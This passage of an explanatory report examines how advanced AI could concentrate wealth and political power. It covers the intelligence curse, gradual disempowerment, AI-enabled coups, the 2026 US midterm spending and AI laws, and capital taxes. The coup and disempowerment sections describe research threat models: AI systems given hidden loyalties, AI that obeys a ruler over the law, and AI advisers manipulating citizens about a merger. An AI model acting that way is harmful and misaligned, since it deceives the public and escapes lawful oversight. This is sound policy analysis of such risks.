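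The model fits some transitions better than others. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, found conflict over redistribution in just over half of the moves to democracy they examined between 1980 and 2000. Ansell and Samuels argue that democracy has often come from newly rich groups who wanted to protect their property from the ruler. On their account, owners of AI might demand limits on government power, though not necessarily votes for everyone.

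### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future with highly capable AI to life in an oil state. Many governments that get their income from oil have little need to tax their citizens, and so little reason to educate them or listen to them. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. This doesn't require cruelty, because a government that no longer relies on pupils' future taxes to recover the cost of a school has a financial reason to cut it.

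Their remedies are to build AI that makes ordinary people more productive instead of replacing them, to strengthen democratic institutions, and to guard against AI disasters by technical means, so that fear of a disaster doesn't become a reason to put AI under the control of a few.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to culture as well as the economy and the state. All three serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI takes over the roles of employees, customers, artists and officials, this dependence weakens, and people's loss of influence in one area adds to their losses in the others. For example, companies with few employees could use their profits to lobby for favorable laws, which could then speed up automation. A company or country that kept people in charge at a high cost would fall behind competitors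 that didn't.

Drago and Laine think power would go to those who control AI. But Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the owners may lose control, because shareholders who can't follow what a company's AI systems are doing have only formal control of it.

AI advisers could help people see the danger coming and vote against it, but only if people can get advice from a source with no stake in the answer and their votes still count. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI could make government more transparent and direct democracy easier. But it also describes a possible future in which two companies supply nearly everyone's AI advisers, and when citizens ask about a merger between the two, the advisers persuade them that it is good for the country.

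### How far the oil analogy holds

Norway is the obvious counterexample. It found oil in 1969, when men and women had both been voting for more than half a century. It taxed the oil companies heavily, put much of the money into a public fund and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. But oil didn't take Norwegians' jobs, so they went on working and paying taxes, and the government still needed them. Norway shows that an established democracy can survive a large influx of easy income, but not what happens when the government no longer needs its workers.

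Researchers also disagree about the direction of cause. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that relied on oil exports were less democratic. But dictatorship could also cause reliance on oil, because a dictator who ruins every other industry leaves his country with little else to export. Haber and Menaldo (2011) tried to avoid this problem by following the same countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when many governments seized control of their oil. They found that since then, oil has made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies.

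If Andersen and Ross are right, the curse depends on the ruler receiving the money directly. AI profits now go mostly to private companies, so governments still have to tax somebody, and a country that imports its AI may receive hardly any of those profits. The finding is also about dictatorships lasting, not democracies collapsing. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even stabilise a democracy, because a government that can pay for schools from oil doesn't have to tax the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. This is the escape in the last row of the table.

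Established democracies are also vulnerable. Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe (2008) found that elections were less competitive in American states that depended more on oil and other resources. For rich democracies, a slow loss of competition seems a more realistic risk than sudden dictatorship.

Most pensioners no longer work or serve in the army, and they cost the state a great deal, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. This shows that the vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who include their children and mostly expect to grow old themselves. A population without jobs might lack such allies.

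### Taking control by force

Power could also change hands abruptly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could remove an old obstacle to coups, the need for many people's help. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part, as in Moscow in August 1991, when a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader who gave orders to machines instead wouldn't face such refusals.

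Davidson and colleagues worry most about three situations. A head of government might openly demand AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone who helps build the systems might give them a hidden loyalty. Or a small group might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. 80,000 Hours adds that an attacker with a large lead in hacking might disable an army's machines or turn them against the government.

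Using AI to seize power requires systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials or strategists, and institutions that rely on them for important tasks. A few people must also control these systems without effective checks, and everyone else must be too slow or too weak to respond. None of these conditions is certain. Armies may refuse to give AI that authority, and competitors may stay too close for anyone to gain a decisive lead. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that most powerful people have an interest in stopping a rival from seizing control. Even a successful coup in one country would leave other governments in place.

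The probability of an AI-enabled coup can't be estimated from past events, because none resembles it closely enough. Some precautions are worth having even if the risk is small, such as testing AI systems for hidden loyalties, requiring several people to approve drastic orders, and building military AI that refuses illegal ones. Such a coup would not necessarily favour people who are rich today. The head of a young AI company could displace both the government and the established rich, then keep power indefinitely.

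### The 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in the American congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs the other network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

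Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but that figure covers only House and Senate races.

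Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't mean it was more effective, because many of its candidates had safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes the practice as giving small sums to near-certain winners to earn their loyalty and improve the group's record. The table shows some less certain races.

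| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th District (Democratic primary) | About $15 million for Alex Bores, over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Between $4.1 and $4.8 million for Darline Graham, depending on the count | Graham lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
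| Florida, governor | Over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but came out in favour of state AI rules |

Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. His defeat was therefore less of a warning to other legislators than it looked. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilised supporters of regulation, and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, will now sit in Congress. Stan recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

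Larger sums were no more effective. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. By White's count, the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. However, more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was crypto money in a single Ohio race, so the total is weak evidence about AI companies.

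These defeats also came during a Democratic landslide. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, so anyone who backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose. The results fit the experiments in which campaigns persuaded hardly anyone in general elections, but don't prove that the money had no effect.

### How much the backlash mattered

Reuters wrote that the elections "swung partly on a backlash to the rapid AI buildout". Voters were hostile to data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs, and the side that wanted to limit them won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Companies can still build elsewhere, and analysts cited in Kanchwala's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expected tighter rules to delay or move projects.

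Polls differ on the effect on Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their choice and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a finding by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, that AI drove only 1 percent of votes, less than any other issue on his list. Both findings could be right, because a voter may care a great deal about a data centre and still put the cost of living first.

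Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic differences. But people often adopt the views of candidates they already like, so some voters may have turned against data centres because Democrats did.

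Politicians' defeats are even weaker evidence. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rates 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as supporters of fast AI development, but that shows nothing without the same figure for the Republicans who won. The backlash probably helped Democrats, but nobody has shown that it decided control of either chamber.

### Who writes the rules

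AI companies also influence laws directly, and the laws of 2026 differ greatly in what they demand.

| | California's SB 813 | White House accord | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed 9 September | Signed 29 September | Signed 6 July |
| Outside audits of AI developers | Optional | Promised by the companies | Compulsory every year from 2028 |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | Up to $3 million per violation |

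California's SB 813 sets up a system of state-approved AI auditors but doesn't require developers to use them. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An audit might therefore give a company some protection in court. The law could still lead to stronger rules. Nine days after signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider much tougher measures, including inspectors inside the leading companies.

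In the White House accord, President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The document has no legal force, so the companies can reverse most of their concessions. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the companies' leaders as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight.

Illinois went further with a law that applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. From 2028, they must publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours and have an outside auditor check every year that they follow their plans, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Because small developers are exempt, the law does little to protect leading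 companies from newcomers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, even though it is binding. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the compulsory audits, but the legislature kept them. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* also reports changes that made the law less burdensome for companies. The start date moved from 2027 to 2028, and private citizens can't sue under it. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.6 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for the largest.

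Companies may support such a law because they think it will make AI safer, or because it requires little of them and prevents something worse. OpenAI published a safety framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A company's support for a law is therefore poor evidence of whether the company wrote it for its own benefit.

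The industry's clearest defeats came when it tried to stop states from making rules at all. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. After the midterms, a co-author of a House bill that would have overridden some state laws began rewriting it to preserve stricter ones.

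Its successes were less visible. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia got permission in December 2025 to sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. A federal bill has to pass both chambers, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature, so a company that likes the present rules has several chances to stop it.

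Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers an explanation for this pattern, arguing that businesses tend to win on technical questions that voters ignore and that their advantage shrinks once the public starts to care. Anyone near a proposed data centre can have an opinion about it, but few people follow chip export licences. Much of the next stage will also be technical and get little public attention. California has until May 2027 to decide who qualifies as an approved auditor, and in Illinois the developers will hire the auditors who check them. Auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient, and few voters will read the audits.

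## How societies have spread gains before, and whether they still can

Rich people and large companies already spend heavily on lawyers, lobbyists and election campaigns, yet most people in rich countries own more and live far better than their great-grandparents did. Those who expect AI to follow the same course argue that competition, saving and public institutions have limited the advantage of money before, even though the rich were free to use all the money they had. The twentieth century provides good evidence for this view, but the early Industrial Revolution provides much less. Nearly all the evidence comes from economies that couldn't run without human work.

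### What inventors keep and what users gain

Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $100 to $80. Until competitors copy it, the inventor can charge almost $100 and keep the difference. Once they do, the price falls towards $80 and buyers gain the $20 instead. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus compared productivity growth with unusually high profits in American business between 1948 and 2001. He concluded that innovators kept only 2 or 3 percent of the value they created.

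If AI created $10 trillion of value, even a 3 percent share would be $300 billion. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over a whole economy, most of it open to imitators, so it may be too low for a technology that only a few companies can supply.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure what AI users gain. They asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They calculated that the average user would want $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. AI companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was only about $14 billion in 2025, so the researchers suggest that "consumers capture most of the welfare gains from these tools." Collis put the users' share at about 93 percent for 2024. Nguyen, in *What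 is generative AI worth?*, gives a newer total of $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

The typical user gains much less than the average suggests. Half of users would give up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that, the total would be about $16 billion. But 12 percent refused even $500. If each of them is counted at exactly $500, they account for nearly half of the total value based on all users' answers. These people aren't especially rich, since income had little to do with the answers and frequent use mattered most.

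The choice was hypothetical, and AI companies may raise prices once they have won customers. Some users may also value AI mainly because their rivals have it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave together. A job applicant might likewise want $100 to give up AI, even though applicants would be no worse off if they all gave it up.

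Even a real gain of this kind doesn't narrow the wealth gap, because people can't invest the enjoyment they get from a free chatbot or leave it to their children.

### Whether AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and only later rebuilt around many small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy too, especially in fields such as medicine, where the danger of mistakes gives organisations reason to be careful. They also expect many people to work supervising AI. If change is that slow, schools, legislatures and courts will have time to respond.

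The figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite partly support this. The share of American adults who use generative AI rose quickly, from 45 percent in August 2024 to 56 percent in November 2025, but AI helped with only 1 to 7 percent of working hours. However, AI agents have taken on much longer tasks since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025, so forecasts based on how people used chatbots have become less reliable.

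Slow change can also help those already ahead. If a bank reorganises itself around AI ten years before its competitors, it has ten years of higher profits to invest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute this. Their argument is mainly about how much time societies have, and they include inequality and concentration of power among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology.

### Homes and pensions

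The economic historian Daniel Waldenström makes the most optimistic case about wealth. His book *Richer and More Equal* (2024) covers six Western countries. In Europe, the richest 1 percent owned well over half of all private wealth before the First World War and own around a fifth today. In the United States, the share owned by the richest 1 percent fell less and has since risen.

Waldenström stresses that the rich didn't have to become poorer for their share of wealth to fall. Suppose the richest 1 percent own 60 units of wealth and everyone else owns 40. If the rich double their wealth to 120 while everyone else's grows to 480, the top share falls from 60 to 20 percent. In 1900, most wealth consisted of farms and businesses that few people owned. Today most of it consists of homes and pension savings, and a majority of families own one or both.

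This is strong evidence that wealth can spread in a market economy. But families bought those homes and filled those pension funds mainly out of wages. Even a mortgage depends on work, because banks lend against future pay. If AI made most people's work nearly worthless, a family that started with nothing couldn't save for a deposit or get a mortgage.

### Engels' pause

In 1845, the German socialist Friedrich Engels published an account of English workers who stayed poor while their employers grew rich. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. The worst decades were at the start of the nineteenth century. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages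 by 123 percent.

| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before average wages began to rise. Meanwhile, capital's share of national income grew from about 20 percent to more than 40 percent, while the shares going to workers and landowners fell. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent.

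Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. The new technology made investment very profitable, but each new job in a growing town needed equipment, a workplace and housing. Employers could rarely make do with less equipment per worker, or use more equipment to replace workers, and Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at only about 0.2 in 1810. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from owners, who saved about a fifth of their profits. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By mid-century, Britain had built up enough capital to match its technology. Owners then had to compete for workers, and wages rose with output.

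Allen set up his model using the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but not in the years between. The model still reproduces the timing of the pause in wage growth, which counts in its favour. It also suggests that politics had little to do with ending the pause. Wages began to rise before Parliament gave the vote to many working men in towns in 1867 and secure legal status to trade unions in 1871. But in 1846 Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept bread expensive and protected landowners' income. Some historians give such policies, along with wars and bad harvests, more weight than Allen does.

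Other historians doubt that income moved to owners at all. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers make become cheaper while the things they buy do not. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 10 shillings, and is paid 6 of those shillings. A better loom raises output to 15 yards, but the price of cloth falls, so all 15 yards sell for 10 shillings. If the weaver still earns 6 shillings, the labour share is still 60 percent. That pay now buys 9 yards of cloth instead of 6, but no more bread.

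Gregory Clark goes further and argues that workers gained more than owners. Allen rejects Clark's figures for both wages and output. The dispute matters for AI because, if Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution isn't an example of machines taking income from workers. He advises economists who want such an example to "look elsewhere." But even by his account, workers waited decades for a better life.

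If Allen is right, the pause ended because more capital made workers scarce, which can happen again only while machines need people.

### Whether levelling needs a catastrophe

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed mass war, revolution, the collapse of states or deadly epidemics. In Japan, for example, the top 1 percent's share of income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to 6.4 percent in 1945, as the government controlled profits and rents, inflation eroded savings and bombs destroyed property. Scheidel finds few cases in which elections, land reform or economic growth reduced inequality as much in peacetime. He also credits the world wars with much of what came later, such as high taxes on the rich and strong unions.

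Waldenström disagrees. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet the share of wealth held by its richest people still fell. In many countries that share kept falling through the 1950s and 1960s, when ordinary families were buying homes. Scheidel can reply that neutral countries also had to arm themselves and raise taxes, and that peacetime governments kept institutions they had built for war. But top wealth shares in Europe have stayed far below their 1910 level through half a century of peace, and the longer this lasts, the harder it is to attribute it entirely to war.

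Scheidel and Waldenström disagree partly because they measure different things. Scheidel relies heavily on income and on sudden falls in inequality, while Waldenström studies the slow growth of wealth below the top. War can explain why the largest fortunes crashed, but not why millions of families later became homeowners.

Neither kind of levelling necessarily ends a family's lead. When the American Civil War ended slavery, slaveholders lost a large part of their wealth. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson (2021) found that by 1900 their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of families that had been equally rich but owned fewer slaves. Marriages and connections to other leading families seem to have helped. In China, the Communists took the old elite's land and later shut its children out of universities. Yet in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina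 and colleagues found that the grandchildren of that elite earn about 16 percent more than other people.

These families lost property but kept knowledge, habits or friends that helped them earn more. If Trammell and Patel are right that these will hardly matter under full automation, a family that lost its fortune then would not recover. The effects of redistributing wealth, or of failing to, would therefore last longer than they have in the past.

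### Seven correcting forces

The table lists the main forces that have spread gains, and what would happen to each if the economy no longer needed human work.

| Force | How it has spread gains | If human work is no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Lowers prices | Still works for people who have money to spend |
| Scarce labour | Raises wages | Stops working |
| Unions | Win better pay by threatening to strike | Strikes lose their force, but political campaigns can continue |
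| Schooling | Gives more people skills that employers pay for | No longer raises pay, but still helps people make decisions |
| Elections | Let the majority choose taxes and services | Still work if governments respect the result |
| Courts | Enforce rules against powerful people and firms | Still work, but also protect large fortunes |
| Taxes and transfers | Move money directly | Still work if governments can tax capital |

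If several companies sell machine work, including the most capable AI, competition for buyers can keep lowering prices however little human work remains. But people with no income can't buy basic goods like bread at any price.

A labour shortage can spread gains only while production needs human workers, and even then it doesn't always do so. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in the late 1340s. Landowners competed for the survivors, and real wages roughly doubled over the next century, although Parliament had tried to freeze pay in 1351. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later responded to a shortage of workers by tying peasants to the land, which kept them from leaving for better pay.

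At their peak in the 1950s, unions represented about a third of American workers. Henry Farber and colleagues, in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), estimate that union households earned 10 to 20 percent more than similar non-union households, and find that unions helped reduce inequality. If AI replaced the workforce, unions would have no labor to withhold. They could still campaign, as a healthcare union did in 2026 when it sponsored a tax on California's billionaires, but they pay for campaigns out of members' wages.

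American towns built secondary schools so quickly that the share of young people who graduated rose from about 9 percent in 1910 to 51 percent in 1940. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008) that this reduced inequality because educated workers became less scarce, which shrank their wage advantage. Schooling didn't end Engels' pause, the period in the early 1800s when British wages stagnated while output grew, since it barely expanded in Britain during those decades. If employers stopped paying for human skill, schooling could still help people judge AI's advice or vote wisely, but it wouldn't close a gap in income.

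*Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (Acemoglu et al., 2015) found that countries collect considerably more tax after becoming democracies, but it found no consistent fall in inequality. Some of the extra money goes to the middle class, and new elites can capture part of the rest. People who lose their jobs to AI could still vote, but governments that no longer need their citizens' work may stop respecting their votes.

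Courts can break up a monopoly without reducing its owner's wealth. In 1911, the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company. He kept shares in the separate firms, their prices rose, and he became richer than before. The same court had blocked a federal income tax in 1895, and it took a constitutional amendment in 1913 to overcome the ruling. None of this depended on anyone's labour, so courts could still break up monopolies or block taxes in an automated economy.

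Taxes and transfers reduce the Gini coefficient of income by roughly a quarter to a third in most rich countries. But about half of these governments' revenue comes from personal income tax and social insurance contributions, which people pay mostly out of wages. If wages shrank, governments would have to collect much more from capital just to keep the pensions and schools they have.

Trammell and Patel think voters would find redistribution easier than it is today, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let high earners keep much of their pay because they want people to work hard and start companies. In a fully automated economy that reason would disappear, and most people regard inherited capital as a less deserved source of income than work. Trammell and Patel also doubt that political power has to come from being useful. They compare it to physical fitness, which people used to get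 from their work and now have to get at the gym. On this view, societies would have to deliberately build new ways of sharing power, which Trammell and Patel don't describe in much detail.

### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose, as their main remedy, a high tax on capital in every country, with higher rates for larger fortunes. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would be more efficient because it wouldn't discourage saving. But ownership would keep concentrating, and so would the power that comes from controlling machines. A progressive tax on spending has another weakness, because the rich can put off spending if they expect a later government to lower the tax.

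One proposal is to tax large inheritances most heavily and add to small ones. According to research cited in support of it, about half of what people leave behind is money they happened to have left when they died, rather than money they saved for their heirs. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing the living would.

The usual objection to taxing capital is that owners will move their money, and automation strengthens it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing factories in place but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country will have twice as much of it as the high-tax country after around a decade. At a return of 100 percent, which they think possible under full automation, this takes no more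 than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need a local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere, including on the open sea.

Countries can now pressure a tax haven because its economy is small. If machines alone determined output, a haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help governments detect cheating and keep their promises to each other, but they call that hope tenuous.

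Owners can't avoid a land tax by moving the land. But a tax on land and other natural resources can't collect more than they earn, which is only a small part of world income. Land taxes would help pay for public services but wouldn't do much to limit the largest fortunes.

A capital tax could also slow growth permanently, because when machines can build more machines, the economy's growth rate depends on how much people reinvest. If capital grows by 20 percent a year, there is 38 times as much after 20 years. If the government takes 2 percent of it each year and gives the money to people who spend it, growth falls to 17.6 percent and there is only about 26 times as much. The loss is smaller if the recipients invest the money instead. Whether the tax is worth the lost growth depends on who would have owned the missing third.

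The people who pay a tax on capital may not bear its whole cost. If the tax makes companies invest less, their workers have less equipment and earn lower wages. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar (2016) estimated that American workers bear 30 to 35 percent of state taxes on companies, owners about 40 percent and landowners the rest. Full automation would weaken this objection, because hardly anyone would earn wages for the tax to reduce. Until then, a country that taxes capital alone may push part of the cost onto its own workers.

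### The votes and the manifesto of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 52 percent voted against it. Voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. Only another popular vote can lift the ban.

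Opponents of California's billionaire tax outspent supporters by ten to one. Head Topics' *California billionaires tax fails* reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million. Money doesn't fully explain the result, since Governor Newsom, the teachers' union and the state medical association also opposed the tax. A third measure, Proposition 41, had the backing of the tax's opponents and also failed.

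On the same ballot, Californians extended a higher income tax on individuals who earn more than $371,000, so the vote wasn't a rejection of all taxes on the rich. Voters in Washington State kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted an 8.4 percent rate on income above that level, WFTV reports. But income taxes miss much of the growth in the largest fortunes. If a founder's shares rise from $10 billion to $11 billion, the extra billion doesn't count as taxable income until the founder sells.

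The campaign also provided some evidence about billionaires leaving to avoid the tax. According to CBS News, a Stanford University study found that those who had already left had taken about $540 billion with them, 30 percent of the wealth the tax might have reached. The study estimated that the tax would probably raise about $30 billion, compared with the supporters' estimate of $100 billion. These departures explain only part of the difference. If $540 billion is 30 percent, about $1.26 trillion remains, and a 5 percent tax on that would raise $63 billion. The lower estimate must also rest on other assumptions, such as avoidance or further departures.

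Critics feared that the state would lose the income tax these people pay every year. California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that loss at less than $1 billion a year, according to Head Topics. At that rate, even $30 billion, the low estimate, would cover the loss for 30 years. Newsom and other opponents thought the damage would be greater.

On 21 November, more than 100 scholars published the Paris Manifesto's *Against the international oligarchy* (2026). The French economist Gabriel Zucman started it, and the signatories include Piketty, Acemoglu and the Nobel laureates Esther Duflo, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz. Infobae's *Un centenar de economistas e intelectuales advierten de que los milmillonarios* (2026) reports that some of them met in Paris that day for a summit on the subject. The signatories call for a minimum tax on the ultra-rich, the recovery of unpaid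 past taxes, stronger protection for independent media, and an "international and deprivatized" form of ownership for AI companies.

Some news reports said the signatories had endorsed a one-off tax of 25 percent. The online text gives no rate, as БНТ's *Нобелови лауреати подкрепиха призива за еднократен данък от 25% върху богатството* points out. In an interview published in La Nación's *El economista que propone gravar a los multimillonarios*, the news agency AFP gave 25 percent as an example, and Zucman defended the levy without naming a rate. He has also long called for a yearly minimum tax of 2 percent on fortunes above about $110 million, which France's parliament has rejected.

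The signatories warn that the wealth of the richest 0.0001 percent of the world's population rose from 3 percent of yearly world output in 1987 to 17 percent in 2026. These figures show a sharp rise in concentration, but they aren't evidence of entrenchment, since some of the largest fortunes, including Elon Musk's, didn't exist in 1987. The signatories' argument that wealth buys political power and political power protects wealth is about entrenchment, so it needs other evidence.

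A yearly tax also slows the growth of a fortune's lead, whereas a one-off tax only sets it back for a time. A fortune that earns 7 percent a year recovers from a one-off tax of 5 percent in about nine months, and from one of 25 percent in a little over four years. A yearly tax of 2 percent would cut the fortune's growth over 30 years from 7.6-fold to 4.2-fold. The fortune would still pull ahead of savings that earn 4 percent, but much more slowly.

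### Public funds and shares for everyone

A government could own assets itself instead of taxing their owners each year. Alaska has put part of its oil income into a public fund since the 1970s, and since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the payments didn't reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. But the dividend competes with other public spending, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half when oil income fell.

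A dividend people could live on would need a far larger fund. Paying each of about 340 million Americans $10,000 a year would take $3.4 trillion annually. If the fund could safely pay out 4 percent of its value a year, it would have to hold $85 trillion, nearly half of all American household wealth. If AI raised the safe rate to 12 percent, about $28 trillion would be enough.

A government could build up such a fund by collecting a tax in shares instead of cash. If each large company issued new shares every year equal to 2 percent of its existing shares and gave them to the fund, the fund would own about a third of each company after 20 years. No company would have to sell equipment or borrow money to pay the tax, and the public would keep its shares even if the founder emigrated. Investors would still expect a smaller share of future profits, so some might invest less or register new companies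 abroad.

The fund's managers would also have a great deal of power. Norway limits this by capping its fund's stake in any company at 10 percent of the voting shares. The cap makes it harder for politicians to run companies through the fund, but it also stops the public from controlling what the companies do.

The Paris signatories want to go much further with AI. Zucman told AFP that AI companies draw on the whole of human knowledge, so they could reasonably belong to everyone through a non-profit foundation. БНТ reports that a longer version of the manifesto, published as a book, would place AI developers under international non-profit organisations with a cooperative and decentralised structure. A foundation has no shareholders to enrich, but it still needs money for computing power and a way to choose its leaders. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, set up a profit-making arm in 2019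 to attract investors, and reorganised in 2025, leaving its foundation with about a quarter of the company. A single worldwide owner might also hold more power over AI than any company does now.

The third approach is to give people shares of their own. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028, and families may add up to $5,000 a year. At a 7 percent annual return, the account holds about $3,400 when the child turns 18 if the family adds nothing, and about $173,000 if it adds the maximum. A scheme that gives every child the same start can therefore widen the wealth gap if it also lets rich families save more. Larger payments to poorer children would reduce this effect.

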